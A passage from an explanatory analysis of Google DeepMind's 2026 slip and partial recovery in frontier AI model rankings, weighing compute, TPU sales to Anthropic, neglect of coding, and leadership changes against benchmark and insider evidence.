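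This lead lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). The new model scored 65, while Carbon's score, after a small revision, was 60. Only selected users had access to Carbon when it first took the lead. If we count only models that anyone can use, Google led for an even shorter time, or perhaps not at all.

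OpenAI passed Carbon as well, on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which works out to about 62. Neon came out a day later and scored 61, which put it third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. 字母榜's comparison makes Neon look like the leader because it used Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6.2 Sol (57), which were not their companies' best models. Neon scored 61 at its highest effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer. At the next setting down it scored 60, the same as Carbon.

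But Neon is much cheaper than Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon cost an average of $6.44 per task in the index and took about 21 minutes. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Someone with a fixed budget could reasonably choose Neon, even though Fable 5.2 is more capable.

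Google has also nearly closed the gap in coding, its weakness since Gemini 2.5. On a combined test of coding agents, which work through programming tasks on their own, Neon scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. A one-point difference is too small to call a lead, especially since each model ran in its own company's coding software. In Google's own published results, Opus 5.5 was ahead of Neon on two coding tests by about one percentage point or less.

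SemiAnalysis was less impressed with Neon. Its GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where it expects AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it found the model poor at software engineering. It called Neon an impressive improvement for Google "but still overrated".

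Google's strongest result is with Arena's voters. In the week of 23 to 29 November, IT之家 listed Carbon first with 1527 points, Argon second with 1520 and Neon third with 1512, tied with Meta's Muse Wonder. In Arena's separate ranking for agents, Fable 5.2 was first and Neon second. People therefore seem to prefer Google's models most often for ordinary questions and answers, while Anthropic's best model does better on long, difficult tasks. Fable 5.2 was still the top model on 3 December, when Raschka compared open and closed models.

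Google did not lead in overall capability in early December 2026, but it was close behind, and much closer than in the summer.

| Date | Measure | Leading model | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | LMArena | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | Behind |
| March 2025 | LMArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First, by about 40 points |
| August 2025 | LMArena | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Behind |
| November 2025 | LMArena and Artificial Analysis | Gemini 3 Pro | First on both |
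| Early August 2026 | Arena, text | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Outside the top five |
| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Sixth, with Argon |
| 28 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, with limited access |
| 18 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Third, with Neon |
| 23–29 November 2026 | Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, second and third |

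## Was the cause compute, its allocation or the organisation?

Google fell behind in 2026 mainly because it neglected coding in 2025 while its rivals prioritised it. A shortage of chips probably made the problem worse. Google's total compute explains much less, because Anthropic probably had less compute than DeepMind when it took the lead.

### The forecast that compute would win

In August 2023, when Google was clearly behind OpenAI, Patel and Nishball predicted in "Google Gemini Eats The World" that Google's chips would soon put it ahead. They used the term "GPU rich" for the handful of organisations with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Almost everyone else was "GPU poor", even well-known companies such as Hugging Face and Databricks. By their account, Google had the most computing power of all. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly attacked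 the article, according to Latent Space.

Patel and Nishball expected Google to use five times as much compute for pretraining by the end of 2023 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In the current version of their article, they see a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2024. The figure is 100 times in a copy of the introduction on another website, so SemiAnalysis apparently lowered it after publication.

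Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models from the period:

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |

By the end of 2023, Google had trained Gemini Ultra with more compute than GPT-4 took, probably two or three times as much rather than five. The estimate for Ultra is based partly on its test scores, and Epoch's estimates from scores alone are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so five times is still possible.

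The prediction for 2024 is harder to check because Epoch has no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, but the number of chips shows what was feasible. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that, it completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A 100-day training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed more than 600,000 H100e, and DeepMind had only about 420,000 at the end of 2024. A run 20 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 120,000, which DeepMind had. xAI trained Grok 3 at that scale with roughly half of DeepMind's compute.

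Patel and Nishball also underestimated how fast OpenAI's computing power would grow. They assumed it would quadruple its number of GPUs in two years, which they considered generous. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Faster chips account for some of the difference, but OpenAI also rented far more chips than they forecast.

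Google's lead in 2025 gives the forecast some support. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Gemini 3's strength came from improvements in pretraining, an area where OpenAI had been struggling. The investment firm Bridgewater noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek attributed its model's lag behind Gemini 3 to having less compute for pretraining. However, DeepSeek had far fewer chips than OpenAI, so its experience is weak evidence about why Google passed OpenAI. Google has not published how much compute it used to train Gemini 3, and better pretraining can also come from better data or methods.

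A bigger training run doesn't always produce a better model. Grok 3's run was the largest in Epoch AI's list, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in LMArena's ranking about a month after Grok 3's release. GPT-5, which then took first place from Gemini 2.5 Pro, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The compute available for research may therefore matter more than the size of the final run, and DeepMind and OpenAI probably had similar amounts of research compute.

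Anthropic is stronger evidence against the compute explanation. It ended 2025 with about three quarters of DeepMind's estimated compute, yet it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is about a one-in-five chance that Anthropic had more compute than DeepMind. But DeepMind may have had nearly as much for research and training alone as Anthropic had in total, including what it used to serve customers. Anthropic added compute in 2026, though most of it probably arrived too late to help with Mythos Preview.

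The size of Google's fleet also can't explain why the lead changes every few months. Google had more chips in February 2026, when it lost first place on LMArena, than in November 2025, when it gained it. Many of these short swings come from release dates, since a lab tends to do best just after releasing a new model. The analyst Benedict Evans wrote in his newsletter *23 November 2025* (2025) that another top model would follow Gemini 3 "in a month or two", and OpenAI had one by January. It is harder to explain why Google then went seven months without releasing a new flagship.

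### Selling chips to competitors

One possible reason is that Google was supplying chips to its competitors. In the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. This doesn't include the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rented from Google Cloud, or the hundreds of thousands more that Google had agreed to rent to Anthropic and Meta.

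Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, adds up the figures in the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and finds about $400 billion of spending linked to TPUs, roughly half of Anthropic's compute commitments. Some of that may pay for other chips that Google Cloud rents out, and at least $125 billion of it is Anthropic's estimate of what it might spend later. In October 2026 OpenAI was also planning to buy TPUs, and Oracle announced that it would offer them in its cloud from 2027.

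Kan and colleagues argue that Google Cloud and DeepMind fought over chips and that Cloud won. They think Meta and SpaceX can rent out spare compute and still take it back for their own researchers. Google signed long contracts instead. They attribute this to a lack of conviction about advanced AI.

Google's case for selling compute is partly financial. Cloud revenue grew 82% year on year to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 103% to $30.7 billion in the third. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September that its AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years, and that servers with Google's own chips take half as long as those with GPUs (Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*). Five-year deals make up most of the value of its infrastructure contracts, so a typical server should make money for at least three years after covering its cost. Gemini brings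 in much less, and SemiAnalysis put its annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter.

Sundar Pichai also denies that Gemini comes second. In July he said that Google's "first priority" in allocating TPUs was what it needed to compete at the frontier (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He said Google was meeting some of the outside demand by putting TPUs in customers' data centres, or in those of other companies. If Google is short of buildings and electricity, selling those chips takes little compute from DeepMind, because Google couldn't have run them itself. But if the manufacturer can't make enough chips, every TPU that Google sells is one it could have used. Cai describes the supply of TPUs as constrained, which suggests that the sales do take some compute from DeepMind.

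The direct sales to Anthropic can't have caused Google's slump, because SemiAnalysis counts them from July 2026 and Google was already behind by the spring. The earlier rentals are a more plausible cause because they gave Anthropic compute that DeepMind might have used, although Anthropic could have rented elsewhere if Google had refused.

There is some direct evidence that DeepMind was short of chips. Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left fewer resources for important areas such as coding. Pichai told analysts in July that Google would expand its infrastructure to ease the shortage of TPUs, including those it needed for training. This is compatible with his claim that Gemini has priority, because a lab can have priority and still get fewer chips than it wants. But the lab's leaders were responsible for deciding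 which projects got fewer chips.

### Coding, two headquarters and departures

DeepMind engineers put much of the blame on the neglect of coding. Nolan (2026) interviewed three current employees and one former employee for the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One engineer said the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were working on coding and agents. Coding tools later became the basis for products that other office workers use, such as Anthropic's Cowork, so falling behind in coding mattered more than it had seemed.

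Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in July. All three engineers said the delays happened because Google had failed to prioritise coding. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

This is the best-supported explanation for the slump. Reuters and Fortune both heard it from company insiders, and public tests had shown Gemini behind Claude in coding since early 2025. Its main weakness is that all the insiders were anonymous. Some may have spoken to both outlets, and engineers who wanted more resources for coding would naturally blame the people who refused them.

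Bloomberg's sources emphasised the distance between Google's AI researchers, who stayed in California and London after Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023. The split complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Four of Cai's sources also said that bureaucracy made Google release models more slowly than its rivals. Counterpoint Research, a consultancy, described the two original labs as "parallel empires" that competed for talent and compute.

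These problems were probably real, but most of them also existed in 2025, when Google took the lead twice. They may explain why a company with so many chips doesn't lead more often, but not why it did well in November and badly in April.

The loss of talent, as an explanation, has a similar problem with timing. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, by then one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, but Google had already been behind for months. Nolan's sources said that people were leaving partly because they were frustrated with being behind, as well as exhausted by 60-hour weeks and attracted by shares in companies about to go public. The departures therefore look at least as much like a result of the slump as a cause. However, Kan and colleagues say that many of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement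 learning had also left, and some of them may have gone early enough to contribute to the slump.

In 2023 Patel and Nishball wrote that top researchers were choosing employers partly by how many GPUs each one had. In 2026 Google owned more compute than anyone else, but Shazeer and Jumper still left.

### The change of 5 August 2026

Sergey Brin, a co-founder with no executive title but a great deal of voting power, had been trying to speed up Gemini for months. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin also used his influence to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Brin said in June that he would "poke and prod" the Gemini team, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, organised the groups and got them to deliver.

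On 5 August Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind's daily work, reporting directly to Pichai. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who both helped lead Gemini, left with two other senior engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, to start a company called Discovery Loop.

Google presented the change as good news in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not moving to California and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Some evidence suggests that Hassabis chose to go. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for a year and had always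 been more interested in science.

Others thought Google's leaders had lost patience with Hassabis. 鲍, in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, relayed a Financial Times report that executives were increasingly unhappy with how little attention he paid to making money. One example was his decision to give AlphaFold away. A person close to Google disputed that there was any tension. Both accounts could be partly true, and neither shows that Hassabis caused the slump. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken over Gemini's development more than a year before the announcement. If so, he was overseeing it when Gemini 3 took the lead, when Google fell behind and when Gemini 4 was in training.

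### "Dropped to zero"

Two days after the change, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of ever having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They rejected the argument that new leaders could start afresh and improve the odds, because they blamed Google's slow, timid and bureaucratic culture rather than Dean or Shazeer. They also thought Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both have better models than Google by the end of the year.

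Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, was less absolute. He thought Google might never lead again but probably didn't need to, because most people want AI that works well inside their email, maps and documents at a reasonable cost. Running the most powerful models for billions of users would also be far too expensive. If he is right, renting chips to Anthropic may be a sensible use of them, regardless of the effect on Gemini's ranking.

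The SemiAnalysis verdict was wrong. Less than twelve weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the Artificial Analysis index. Only selected users had access to the model, and Anthropic retook the lead within two weeks, but a company with no chance of leading would not have got that far. In mid-November Google was still third on the index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither Meta nor SpaceXAI had passed it on that measure.

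SemiAnalysis was right that Google was well behind in August, and Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which SemiAnalysis said it had quietly cancelled. But SemiAnalysis was wrong to treat the departures as a sign that Gemini 4 would be poor. It also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells research to investors. The article advertised its paid forecasts of chip shipments and AI revenue, and its main argument was that Gemini's failure would be good for Google Cloud. That is a reason to be careful with its more dramatic claims, though it doesn't make its estimates of TPU sales wrong.

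Gemini 4 is not good evidence for the reorganisation either. Pichai said in July that Google was already training it, and Argon came out only eight weeks after the reorganisation. Carbon and Neon came late enough for the reorganisation to have had more effect, but they built on work begun before it.

Pichai gave a more technical explanation, saying that the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models (the models produced by pretraining) and that Google was being "very ambitious" with Gemini 4. That suggests compute did matter to the recovery, although Google hasn't published how much it used. Google was also working harder on coding by then. One of Nolan's engineers said coding had become a "big focus", and Artificial Analysis found that Carbon scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

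Public evidence can't separate the effect of the larger model from that of the work on coding. Both required chips, which Google's leaders had to decide to give to Gemini, so it is hard to treat allocation and organisation as competing explanations. Google's large fleet of chips made a quick recovery possible, but it had not prevented the company from neglecting coding a year earlier.
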